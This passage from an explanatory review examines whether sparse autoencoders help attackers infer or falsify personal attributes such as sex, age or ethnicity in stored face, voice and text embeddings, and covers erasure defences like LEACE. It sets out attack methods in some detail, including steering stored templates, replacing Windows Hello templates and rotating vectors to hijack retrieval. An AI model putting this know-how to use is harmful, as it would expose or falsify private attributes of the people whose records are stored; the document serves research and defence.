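Suppose there are four equally common embeddings, two from people with an illness and two from people without it. The embedding carries one bit of information about whether a person is ill, and a classifier could be right every time. If the autoencoder gives identical features to one embedding from each group, a classifier using the features can only guess for those two. The features then carry half a bit, and the best possible accuracy is 75%.

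How much of a template a real autoencoder loses depends on the autoencoder's size. SCOUT's autoencoders, which use 32 features per template on average, lose up to about 40% of a template's squared length. One of the larger FaceMINT autoencoders loses almost nothing, and Todorov and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between its rebuilt templates and the originals. But it uses 400 active features to describe a template of 512 numbers, so its description is hardly simpler than the template itself.

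The 40% of squared length that is lost might contain all of the information about an attribute or none of it. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) examined systems that send a sparse version of a network's activations to another computer. Making the activations sparser reduced the amount of data much faster than it reduced what an attacker could reconstruct. Most of the leakage, including leakage of identity, came from which activations were nonzero, and very little came from their values. These systems didn't use sparse autoencoders, but the result is a good reason not to treat a poor reconstruction as a privacy protection.

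The inequality also applies only to the best possible classifier, which an attacker with 50 labelled examples can't build. With few labels, Song and Raghunathan's authorship attack worked better on embeddings than on the sentences themselves because of what the encoder had already learned. A dictionary trained on 17 million face templates might help a classifier in the same way, but only experiments can show whether it does.

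### Whether sparse features save labels

There is a reasonable argument that sparse features should extract more than a simple classifier. A typical feature in SCOUT's dictionary of 8,192 is active on one template in 256. Suppose an attacker has photographs of two people with an attribute and two without it. An unrelated feature has about a 1 in 66,000 chance of being active on both people with the attribute and neither of the others. The chance that at least one unrelated feature in the whole dictionary passes this test is only about one in eight. If some feature matched the attribute perfectly, four photographs would therefore usually be enough to find it, whereas a linear probe has to learn 512 weights.

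In real data, two bald people are probably both men and may both be old, so features for those attributes would pass as well. A feature can also be inactive on many of the inputs it ought to detect. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on those too. Of 1,347 easily interpreted features, only 82 (6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. But the test was lenient, because close imitations of the strongest examples are easier to detect than the full range of inputs the feature's label covers. On average, features from larger dictionaries were active on a smaller share of the new texts.

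In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of whether sparse features help a classifier. They collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a named historical figure was male or whether a tweet expressed happiness. For each text, they took the language model Gemma-2-9B's hidden state at the last token, which summarises the text in one vector much as an embedding does. To build a sparse probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

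They compared this with five kinds of classifier on the original vectors, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks. It would have been easy to favour sparse features by trying many versions and reporting the best test score. Instead, the researchers imagined someone who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether that person's test score improves when sparse probes are among the options. They varied the conditions in ways that should have favoured sparse features:

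| Condition | Range tested | Effect of sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of labels | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Uneven classes | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

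The results for shifted data matter to an attacker whose labelled examples come from a different source than the stolen vectors. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, so it was closer to a feature for the English words than for living rooms.

Sparse probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, the share rose to 19.6% when the sparse probe could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. It then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use the whole text too. Someone with one stored vector per record can't use the whole text with either kind of probe, so the 2.2% is probably the better guide.

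In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues came to a similar conclusion on a single task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on new datasets that used unfamiliar tricks to disguise requests. A linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. Single features did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompts, but clearly worse on the new ones.

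They also trained a linear probe on the vectors that the autoencoder rebuilt, to measure how much useful information the autoencoder loses. The probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones, so the loss was hard to see from familiar prompts alone.

Sparse features showed one possible advantage when labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences, in a dataset where a quarter of the labels differed from the judgments of a panel of language models. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, this feature matched the panel's judgments far more often than logistic regression did. But the two methods had about the same accuracy overall, so the feature must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled sentences. An attacker with unreliable labels might benefit from a single feature, but this is one case,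 and the broader test with flipped labels showed no average benefit.

### Newer autoencoders

Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight types of autoencoder published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer types did slightly better, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Better autoencoders might still change the result, though the studies from 2026 don't give much more reason to expect it.

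Nobody knows which features a real network uses, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained five types of autoencoder on artificial vectors. They generated the vectors, of 768 numbers each, from 16,384 known directions, with correlations and hierarchies like those in real data. They scored each learned feature as a detector for the true direction it matched best. No type of autoencoder performed perfectly, and the features made poor probes, as Kantamneni and colleagues had found with real language models. The artificial data matched the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders exactly, so real embeddings are unlikely to be easier.

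*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared single sparse features with single coordinates of the original representation, using the same labels for both. For each class, it chose one feature and one coordinate using 600 texts, then tested them on 1,200 others. The coordinate had the higher AUROC in all 18 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.18. Each of the nine coordinate scores appears in two comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than 18 independent wins would be, but sparse training clearly hadn't produced better detectors.

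Training may not be the reason a single feature does well, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set core parts of the autoencoder at random and never trained them. The best single features from these partly random autoencoders were about as accurate as those from fully trained ones. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A dictionary of random directions might therefore contain a feature that detects baldness about as well as the one SCOUT found, and Todorov and colleagues don't report checking for this.

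Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that apparent disagreements about the usefulness of sparse autoencoders often reflect different tasks, labels and baselines. They recommend comparing sparse probes with supervised probes on the original vectors, using matched information. In such comparisons, sparse features have seldom done better. Most of the evidence concerns hidden states inside language models, so it doesn't rule out a different result for face templates, but anyone who expects one now needs to provide evidence for it.

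### Finding attributes nobody thought to seek

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept the negative results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. In a probing test, the researcher names a concept in advance and tests whether a method can detect it. AxBench, another large evaluation they discuss, did this with 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the sparse autoencoder. In the successful uses, the researcher doesn't know which concept matters, and the autoencoder's dictionary supplies candidates.

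Their main example starts with a collection of texts and an outcome, such as news headlines and the number of readers who clicked on them. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the headlines' embeddings, select features that predict clicks, and have a language model describe what each one detects. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting numbers directly from the embedding, asking a language model for ideas, or using older methods of topic analysis. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

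An attacker could adapt the procedure. Suppose an insurer holds embeddings of customers' letters and knows which customers later made expensive claims. It could look for features that predict claims and discover that one of them detects mentions of caring for a sick relative. The insurer would need to run some readable letters through the encoder to work out what the feature means. It would also need to guard against chance correlations, because if it tested 8,192 features unrelated to claims at the usual 5% significance level, about 410 would appear to predict them.

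After using the sparse autoencoder to find an attribute to target, the insurer would no longer need the dictionary. Peng and colleagues point out that once researchers have a description of a feature, they can label the texts for that concept directly and ignore the feature's activations, so an unreliable feature does little harm. An attacker who can't read the stolen records could instead label public texts, embed them and train an ordinary probe to infer the attribute.

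This help is less useful to an attacker than to a researcher, because the most damaging attributes, such as sex, ethnicity, religion and illness, are also the most obvious ones to try. A dictionary helps more when embeddings record something peculiar to the data, like the chest tubes in He and colleagues' X-rays. A recipient who had never considered chest tubes might notice a feature that was active only on images containing one. A custodian could run the same search before releasing the embeddings.

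Features can also be named automatically. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a dictionary on CLIP's image embeddings and labels its features using CLIP's embeddings of a large vocabulary. This works because CLIP embeds images and words in the same space. But an attacker with stolen CLIP embeddings could also match them against the vocabulary directly, without a dictionary. Ordinary face encoders don't accept words, so an attacker would need photographs to interpret the features of face templates.

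Simpler methods can sometimes reveal the same patterns as sparse features. Smith and colleagues noticed from their sparse features that only the harmless prompts in an early dataset contained questions, a flaw they might otherwise have missed. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and machine writing, where the machine's texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They found it again by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at the text that scored highest. However, the probe could reveal only one pattern at a time and needed a labelled distinction to start from. The clearest advantage of a dictionary of sparse features is that it offers thousands of patterns without needing labels.

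### What SCOUT saves

SCOUT doesn't provide this advantage, because its user has to describe the attribute first. It doesn't reduce the number of labels needed either, since CLIP's labels could also be used to train a probe. Fitting a logistic regression to those 2,048 templates should take seconds, and the attacker could skip training an autoencoder. Reading an attribute from a stolen template takes about the same amount of computation with either method, since each computes one weighted sum of 512 numbers and compares it with a threshold.

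A probe has another advantage if an attribute is spread over several features. Suppose four independent features each rise by one standard deviation in people who have the attribute. For normally distributed scores with equal variance in both groups, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations. One feature has a gap of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. Adding the four features doubles the gap, because the differences add up faster than the noise, and raises the AUROC to 0.92. A linear probe can learn to combine features this way, which someone using only SCOUT's best single feature can't do. FaceMINT's separate features for young Asian men and other narrow groups suggest that such splitting is common in face templates.

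Todorov and colleagues designed SCOUT to edit templates. They don't report its accuracy at inferring attributes, so their results don't show how far behind a probe it would be. Its features might even outperform a probe when CLIP's labels are wrong, as the grammar feature did on mislabelled sentences.

The best argument for a dictionary is that people can share and reuse it. Someone could train one for a popular face encoder, name its features and publish it. An attacker could then download it and read dozens of attributes from stolen templates without any photographs, labels or access to the encoder. Kantamneni and colleagues note that a public website, Neuronpedia, already describes features of language models. But people can also publish probes. A probe for one attribute of a 512-number template has only 513 numbers, while the part of SCOUT's autoencoder that computes features has about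 4.2 million. A shared probe would probably be more accurate for its attribute, but a dictionary would cover attributes that nobody had trained a probe for. Either would work only on embeddings from the encoder it was made for.

A reused dictionary also has to suit the data. In *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, an early test on film reviews, a classifier was worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones when it used sparse features instead of the original hidden states. A commenter found that one of the autoencoders had the same two features active on every review, which gave the classifier almost no information to tell them apart. A dictionary trained on general text could fail in the same way on a hospital's notes, which resemble one another much more than ordinary documents do.

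### Whether voices are different

Wu and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are unsuited to speaker embeddings. If this is correct, sparse autoencoders are even less likely to outperform the older methods on those embeddings. Wu and colleagues' alternative, LISE, reduces an embedding of 512 numbers to 35 components and raises the error rate in recognising speakers only from 2.30% to 3.08%. A small set of continuous qualities can thus preserve most of what distinguishes one voice from another. They conclude that thousands of sparse features are the wrong way to describe a voice.

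The argument is weaker than it looks, because a sparse feature has a strength that can vary continuously as a voice gets brighter or darker. Three of the 35 components captured the language being spoken, which is the kind of category sparse features should suit. In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues had also used sparse features of whole utterances to classify accents. The listening test doesn't settle the privacy question, because it tested whether people can hear a component, not whether an attacker could predict someone's age from it.

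### The missing comparison

A fair test would give every method the same labelled examples and score it on people none of the methods had seen. For faces, the examples could be the ones CLIP chooses for SCOUT. These are the methods worth including:

| Method | What it learns from the labelled examples | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the template | A weight for each of the 512 numbers | The standard attack |
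| Difference of means | The average template of each group | Has less to learn, so may suit small samples |
| Best single sparse feature | Which feature to use, and a threshold | SCOUT's approach |
| Probe on 20 sparse features | Which features to use, and their weights | Allows for attributes split over several features |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt template | A weight for each of the 512 numbers | Measures what the autoencoder lost |
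| Best feature from a random dictionary | Which feature to use, and a threshold | Shows whether training the dictionary helped |

The difference of means is simple enough to compute by hand. The embeddings of the invented woman's two photographs from the first section average (2, 1.5, 1.5), and the man's embedding is (−2, 2, 1). Subtracting his from her average gives the direction (4, −0.5, 0.5), along which her photographs score 8.5 and 7.5 and his scores −8.5. With a handful of examples, this method could easily beat a probe that fits every weight, so a comparison that leaves it out would make sparse features look better than they are.

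The comparison should vary the number of labels, since whether sparse features help might depend on it. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which introduces a sparse autoencoder for longer stretches of text, has a suitable design. It tests classifiers on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 labelled documents per class, draws five samples of each size and uses the same samples for every method. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a precaution for tuning a probe by cross-validation. It chooses the sparse features again within each training portion, so that the held-out examples can't influence the choice.

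CLIP's labels are good enough for an attacker to learn from, but the test set should use human labels, or methods that copy CLIP's mistakes will score too well. It should include receding hairlines as well as the baldest heads, in realistic proportions. Nobody in the test set should appear in the photographs used to train the dictionary, because some features correspond to individuals. With 500 people who have the attribute and 500 who don't, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to detect any difference that would matter to an attacker. Each method should also be compared with a baseline that imputes the attribute from obvious facts such as sex, so that a feature for men isn't mistaken for one that detects beards.

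Given the results on text, the linear probe would probably outperform sparse features with 1,024 examples per class. The outcome is much harder to predict with fewer than ten. If sparse features clearly outperformed the probe there, they would be useful to attackers who now have too few labels to train one.

Testing whether sparse features help analysts discover personal attributes would need a separate trial. One group of analysts could receive a set of embeddings with a sparse dictionary, and another the same embeddings with clustering and inversion tools. Both groups would have the same access to the encoder and the same number of hours to list the attributes they could find. The organisers would then train a probe for each listed attribute and count only the attributes that the probes could predict for people outside the training data.

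## Editing attributes in stored embeddings

Anyone with permission to write to a store of embeddings can change what an embedding implies about a person by steering it, which means adding a chosen direction to the stored vector. In laboratory tests on face templates, steered templates produced pictures of balder people and nearly always still matched the right person, though at a lenient matching threshold. Nobody appears to have edited an attribute this way in a deployed system. Attackers who can write to a deployed system can often replace the whole template instead, which is simpler.

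### How steering works

Todorov and colleagues edit a template x with the formula

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖.

Here d is the feature's direction, with length 1, α is the strength of the edit, and the bars denote a vector's length. Face templates have length 1, and the division restores that length after the addition. The edit takes a few thousand arithmetic operations and doesn't require a photograph or the face encoder.

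If the feature's direction d is at right angles to the template x, the edited template x + αd has length √(1 + α²) by Pythagoras' theorem. Its cosine similarity to x is then 1/√(1 + α²), and its cosine similarity to d, which was 0 before the edit, is α/√(1 + α²).

| α | Similarity to the original | Similarity to the feature's direction | Angle of rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 11° |
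| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 22° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |

Two randomly chosen directions among 512 numbers are nearly always close to right angles, so these values are a fair guide to most edits. If the template has a cosine similarity of c to the feature's direction before the edit, the general formula is

(1 + αc) / √(1 + 2αc + α²).

At α = 1, this gives 0.77 when c is 0.2 and 0.63 when c is −0.2. Strengthening an attribute that a face already has therefore changes the template less than adding one it lacks.

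Moving a template along one feature's direction also changes its score for every feature whose direction overlaps with that one. Suppose the directions for baldness and old age have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding the baldness direction d₁ at α = 1 then raises the template's old-age score by 0.3, before the rescaling. An editor who knows the old-age direction d₂ can avoid this by adding (d₁ − 0.3d₂)/0.91 instead, which raises the baldness score by 1 and leaves the old-age score unchanged. SCOUT doesn't make this correction. The average overlap between features in its dictionaries is only about 0.05, but related features may overlap much more. Todorov and colleagues measured only the attribute they meant to change, so a template edited towards baldness could also have scored higher for old age or masculinity.

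Subtracting a direction doesn't necessarily do the opposite of adding it. The baldness feature should be inactive on someone with a full head of hair, so subtracting its direction from that person's embedding has no obvious meaning. To give a bald man hair, an editor would probably need to find a separate feature for hair.

### Edits to face templates

Todorov and colleagues tested the baldness feature for each of their four face encoders on templates of 100 photographs from LFW. They edited each template, used a decoder to turn it into a picture, and used CLIP to score how well the picture fitted descriptions of baldness, on a scale from 0 to 1. At α = 0.4, the edit raised the score by an average of 0.283 to 0.527, depending on the encoder.

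The researchers scored the pictures with different phrases from those they had used to select the feature, and they averaged the gain over 100 combinations of phrases. But they used CLIP for both steps, so its mistakes about baldness could still carry over from the selection to the scoring.

The decoder's invented details are a bigger problem. To check for them, the researchers edited templates for four other concepts and turned them into pictures with two decoders. The gains had the same sign with both decoders but differed in size, so one decoder probably didn't produce the whole effect. But anyone inferring attributes from stored templates would normally run a probe on the templates themselves, and a change in the decoded picture doesn't show that a probe's output would change. Training a probe on unedited templates with human labels, then running it on the edited ones, would have tested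 this without decoding any pictures.

The usual way to change an attribute in a template is to edit the photograph and run it through the encoder again. Todorov and colleagues compared SCOUT with two image editors, StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, on 100 celebrity photographs per concept. Each table cell gives the largest gain, then the similarity to the original template at that gain.

| Concept | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
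|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

Each of these gains is the largest that at least a tenth of the combinations of photograph and encoder reached, rather than an average, so it describes the faces that responded best. This helps explain why the gains are so much higher than those for baldness in the first test.

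Steering changed the templates much less than image editing did, partly because an image editor can spoil the likeness by altering the whole face. But face encoders separate people partly by traits linked to ethnicity, so an edit that really changes a person's apparent ethnicity should also change the template a lot. SCOUT's higher similarity for "East Asian" might partly mean that its edit was less complete.

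"East Asian" is also the only clearly sensitive concept of the four, and steering worked worst on it. If the direction is at right angles to the template, a similarity of 0.76 corresponds to an α of about 0.86, which is nearly twice the strength used for the baldness result but produced a much smaller gain. Steering may have worked worse here because ethnicity is spread over several narrower features, like FaceMINT's feature for young Asian men, so pushing a template along one of them would move it towards only part of the group.

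### Whether an edited template still matches

A false attribute is most useful to an attacker if the edited record still matches its owner. Todorov and colleagues tested this by editing only one template in each pair of LFW photographs, as would happen if someone edited a stored template and its owner then stood in front of a camera. They tried every direction in the dictionary at α = 1. The table shows how often two templates of the same person failed to match.

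| Face encoder | No edit | Average direction | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-iR50 | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| ADA-ViT | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| SWIN-T | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |
| ARC-iR100 | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |

Even the most disruptive direction raised the rate of missed matches by no more than 0.50 percentage points. For two of the encoders, this more than tripled the number of missed matches, but more than 99% of pairs still matched.

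However, the researchers set the threshold so that one in 100 pairs of strangers would match, which is far too lax for most security uses. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a default rate of one in a million when it tests face verification software, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. For logging in to online services, a draft of NIST's guidance tightened the required rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, according to the same site's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

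Whether an edited template still matches depends on the system's threshold, as an invented example shows. Suppose strangers' similarity scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The threshold would be 0.16 for a system that accepts one stranger in 100, 0.26 for one in 10,000 and 0.33 for one in a million. Two photographs of one person, taken in poor light, score 0.40 and pass all three. If an attacker edits one template at α = 1, along a direction at right angles to both templates, the score falls to 0.40 × 0.71, or 0.28, which passes the first two thresholds but fails the strictest. At α = 0.4 the score would be 0.37, which passes all three, so modest edits would probably survive strict matching much better than strong ones.

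LFW is not an adequate test of this. Its standard test has 3,000 pairs of photographs of different people, which is enough to set a threshold for one false match in a hundred but not one in a million. The photographs are also fairly easy to match, so most pairs showing the same person probably score well above the threshold and would still match after losing a lot of similarity.

The published results also leave out the opposite error, in which an edited template matches other people. Suppose a bald stranger's template has a similarity of 0 to the original template and 0.3 to the baldness direction. After an edit at α = 1, the similarity between the stranger's template and the edited one would be 0.3 × 0.71, or 0.21, which is high enough to count as a match at the loosest of the three thresholds. An attacker might welcome such matches, but a system's owner might notice if one record began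 to match many bald men.

### Whether the direction has to come from a sparse autoencoder

Two years before SCOUT, Plesh, Križaj and colleagues also edited face templates by adding directions to them, but found the directions with simpler methods, in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*. One method takes the difference between the mean templates of, say, smiling and neutral faces. Another uses the weights of a linear regression that predicts a label such as head angle. A third, which needs no attribute labels, pastes many people's noses, eyes or mouths onto the same face and finds the directions in which the resulting templates vary most. For the lower face, one of the main directions was facial hair.

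Plesh and colleagues judged the edits by looking at decoded pictures. Edits to head angle worked well on two of their three encoders, with few side effects, but were weaker on the third, which was trained with ArcFace. They didn't measure whether edited templates still matched, and their labels covered only pose, lighting and expression, none of which is sensitive. SCOUT makes nearly the same edit but adds a search by written description and much better measurements.

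Todorov and colleagues compare SCOUT with image editors, but not with these simpler directions. They could have steered along the difference between the mean embeddings of the two groups of photographs that CLIP chose for baldness. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that a sparse autoencoder finds better directions for editing than an attacker could get by averaging labelled embeddings.

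The best direction for fooling one particular linear probe is the probe's weight vector. Suppose this vector has length 1, the threshold is zero and a template scores 0.3. Moving the template back by 0.3 along the vector brings the score to zero with the smallest possible rotation, and leaves a similarity of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95, to the original. If the attacker instead uses a sparse feature at right angles to the template, and each unit of this feature lowers the score by 0.5, the attacker needs α = 0.6 and the similarity falls to 0.86. It is plausible but untested that a sparse feature could still be useful when the attacker doesn't know which classifier the operator uses, since a direction that represents the attribute well should affect most classifiers.

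### Voices and documents

In their September 2026 study of five audio codecs, Wang and colleagues steered many features at once. To make a woman's voice sound male, their method sets up to 30 features associated with men to +α and up to 30 associated with women to −α, but only where those features are already active.

Gender responded most consistently to editing. Edits from female to male shifted it on all five codecs, and much of the change had already happened at α = 0, when the method only switches the chosen features off. After edits from male to female, the classifier that judged the speech labeled it female with near certainty on three codecs, but the effects were weaker on the other two. Making older speakers sound younger also worked on all five codecs, but making young speakers sound older was unreliable. On the codec that responded best, young speakers had an average predicted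 age of 52 after the strongest edit, compared with 33 for unedited speech, while on another codec the edits never raised predicted age. Accent shifts were also uneven, and stronger edits sometimes reversed them.

A speech recogniser also generally made more mistakes on the edited recordings, and a model that predicts sound quality generally gave them lower scores. The chosen features therefore carry information besides the speaker's traits. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the edited voice would still pass as the same speaker, so their results don't show that someone could falsify a trait in a stored voiceprint while keeping the voiceprint usable.

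Editing text embeddings doesn't require a sparse autoencoder either. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) edited embeddings of clinical-trial reports with the same formula as SCOUT, including the rescaling. They took their directions from linear classifiers that separated trials on men from trials on women, and trials on children from trials on older adults. A language model trained to read embeddings then wrote a report from each edited vector, and a second model identified the participants' sex or age. At an α of about 1 or −1, the sex or age of all the participants had changed. Weaker edits produced a mixture, including trials with both sexes and trials on people of intermediate age.

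This is good evidence that a single direction can control a demographic fact in a text embedding, although a trial report describes a group and not a named patient. Fluent output doesn't show that the rest of the record was preserved. Ondov and colleagues gave the language model the average of the embeddings of two unrelated trials, and medical experts who compared the resulting report with a real one picked the invented one as real 44% of the time. The model can evidently write a convincing report from a vector that corresponds to no actual trial.

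Sparse features can also steer sentence embeddings. In published examples, steering turns a statement into a question or gives a passage a nautical theme. These examples are hand-picked, and none of them changes a personal attribute.

### Tampering with stored records

An attacker with write access could, for example, use steering to make a teenager's template look adult while still letting the teenager log in. The edit would matter only if some software estimates age from the stored templates. If the system keeps age in a separate field, the attacker could change that instead. Attribute editing is therefore a narrower threat than attribute inference, which needs only read access.

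Attackers can realistically gain write access to stored embeddings. Kaspersky (2024) reported 24 vulnerabilities in ZKTeco door terminals, which store thousands of face templates. Some of these vulnerabilities let attackers alter the database remotely and add unauthorized people.

The closest demonstration on a widely used product is an attack on Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's system for logging in to work accounts with a face or fingerprint. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* describes the attack, which was developed by researchers at the security company ERNW. The attacker enrols their own face on any computer, decrypts the template database and copies out the template. They then use administrator rights on the victim's computer to replace the victim's template with their own, and log in to the victim's account with their own face. Biometric Update's *Security researchers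 find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* covers the researchers' presentation at the Black Hat security conference. Both this attack and the ZKTeco flaws involve adding or replacing whole records, which is more useful to an intruder than editing an attribute such as baldness in the victim's template.

Attackers can also tamper with text databases to control what a search returns. Li and colleagues did this by adding a few vectors that became the nearest neighbours of most queries. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) altered existing vectors, which is closer to steering. They studied systems that receive texts with precomputed embeddings. A digital signature on such a package proves who published it, but not that each vector was computed from its text. The recipient can embed the texts again and reject any vector whose similarity to the new one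 is below a tolerance τ.

An attacker can still rotate a vector by up to arccos τ and pass that check. Suppose the right document is 50° from a query and the closest wrong one is 53° away. If the recipient tolerates a rotation of 4°, the attacker can turn the wrong document's vector to 49° from the query, and the search will return it first. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the 3° difference the margin. An attacker can hijack any query whose margin is smaller than the tolerance.

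The tolerance has to be large when a database compresses its vectors, because compression changes them too. The error is a fraction of a degree for formats that store one byte per number, but tens of degrees for product quantisation, which replaces each group of numbers with the nearest entry in a codebook. On an index of 57,638 documents compressed this way, the altered vectors all passed the check and put the attacker's document first for 25% of the targeted queries. An attribute edit at α = 0.4 rotates a template by about 22°, so a tolerance of tens of degrees might miss it. For compressed stores, the researchers recommend comparing the compressed codes themselves and replacing accepted codes with the verifier's own.

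A face recognition system that has deleted its photographs can't recompute its templates, but it could sign each one at enrolment so that any later change would invalidate the signature. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) proposes this for embeddings in general, after finding no built-in integrity check for vectors in seven widely used vector stores. Signing doesn't help if the attacker has the signing key or supplies a false template at enrolment. For systems that match faces on a central server, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require controls such as encryption and access restrictions, which make it harder to read or write templates.

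### Defensive uses

The owner of a store could use the same kind of edit to hide an attribute instead of falsifying it. SCOUT's results offer little support for this, because they measure how well an edit adds an attribute, not how much of the original a probe could still recover. A man's template edited towards a feature for women may still contain many other signs that he is a man. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test for methods that remove gender or ethnicity. They train four kinds of classifier to recover the attribute from the altered templates, count the strongest result, and measure matching at false match rates as low as one in 10,000.

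An auditor could also use steering to test for bias, by adding glasses or a beard to thousands of templates and checking whether the system's decisions change. This test is of limited use for face matching, because the matcher only computes a cosine similarity, and the steering formula already determines how that will change. If a system makes more mistakes on one ethnic group, the likely cause is how the encoder represents photographs of that group. Editing the photographs would be a better test, because edits to templates bypass the encoder.

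Template edits are more informative about classifiers that take embeddings as input. A hospital that diagnoses collapsed lungs from X-ray embeddings could shift each embedding along a direction for sex and count how many diagnoses change. Because a large enough shift in any direction could change some diagnoses, the hospital would need to compare the result with shifts of the same size along random directions, as Wang and colleagues did with random features for voices. It would also need to check that the direction for sex doesn't overlap with signs of the disease.

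## Removing an attribute before an embedding is stored

Steering a template towards the opposite attribute leaves many other signs of the original in place. Erasure methods are more thorough. They transform every embedding before storage to stop a classifier from predicting the attribute. The best-known method works very well against linear probes, but a small neural network can often still predict the attribute about as accurately as before. Stronger methods exist for face templates, but they cause more missed matches.

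### Making two groups equal on average

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, changes embeddings so that people with an attribute and people without it have the same average embedding. It does this by multiplying every embedding by one fixed grid of weights and adding a constant. Of all such transformations that equalise the averages, LEACE has the smallest average squared change. For a yes-or-no attribute, the formula that He and colleagues give simplifies to

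x′ = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

Here μ is the average of all the embeddings, d is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in an embedding varies and which numbers vary together. The fraction is a linear score for the attribute. LEACE multiplies d by this score and subtracts the result from the embedding. The two groups' average scores differ by exactly 1, so this removes the difference between their average embeddings.

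Suppose two people with an attribute have embeddings (1, 3) and (1, −3), and two people without it have (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). LEACE sets the first number to zero for everyone, which leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3) for the people with the attribute and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the people without it. Both groups now average (0, 0).

A linear probe trained on these erased embeddings can do no better than give everyone the same answer. Its score is a weighted sum, so both groups have the same average score whatever the weights are. The usual losses are convex, so a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. Giving everyone that average score is therefore at least as good as giving them different scores. In the example, a probe with a weight of 1 on the second number has an average loss of 1.18, compared with 0.69 for answering "50%"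 every time. The best probe gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

But squaring the second number gives 9 for both people with the attribute and 1 for both people without it. LEACE equalised the averages but left the difference in spread, which a neural network can learn to use.

Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE to ArcFace templates of real faces and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the result. A linear classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network's barely changed, from 95.8% to 96.0%. Even before LEACE was applied, the linear classifier was much less accurate than the neural network. Askari and Golnari found much smaller gaps between linear and nonlinear probes on chest X-rays, so the size of the gap depends on the data. Öztürk and colleagues also trained and tested on different photograph collections, which may have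 hurt the linear classifier more.

The guarantee also covers only the embeddings used to fit the transformation, because the group averages of new people will differ slightly. He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four image encoders. On new people, linear attackers averaged an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, and neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

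### When the attribute goes with the permitted task

Suppose a custodian releases X-ray embeddings for detecting collapsed lungs. Most patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, so someone can impute the presence of a tube from the permitted diagnosis alone. The custodian can at most remove the conditional leakage, which is what the embedding reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does.

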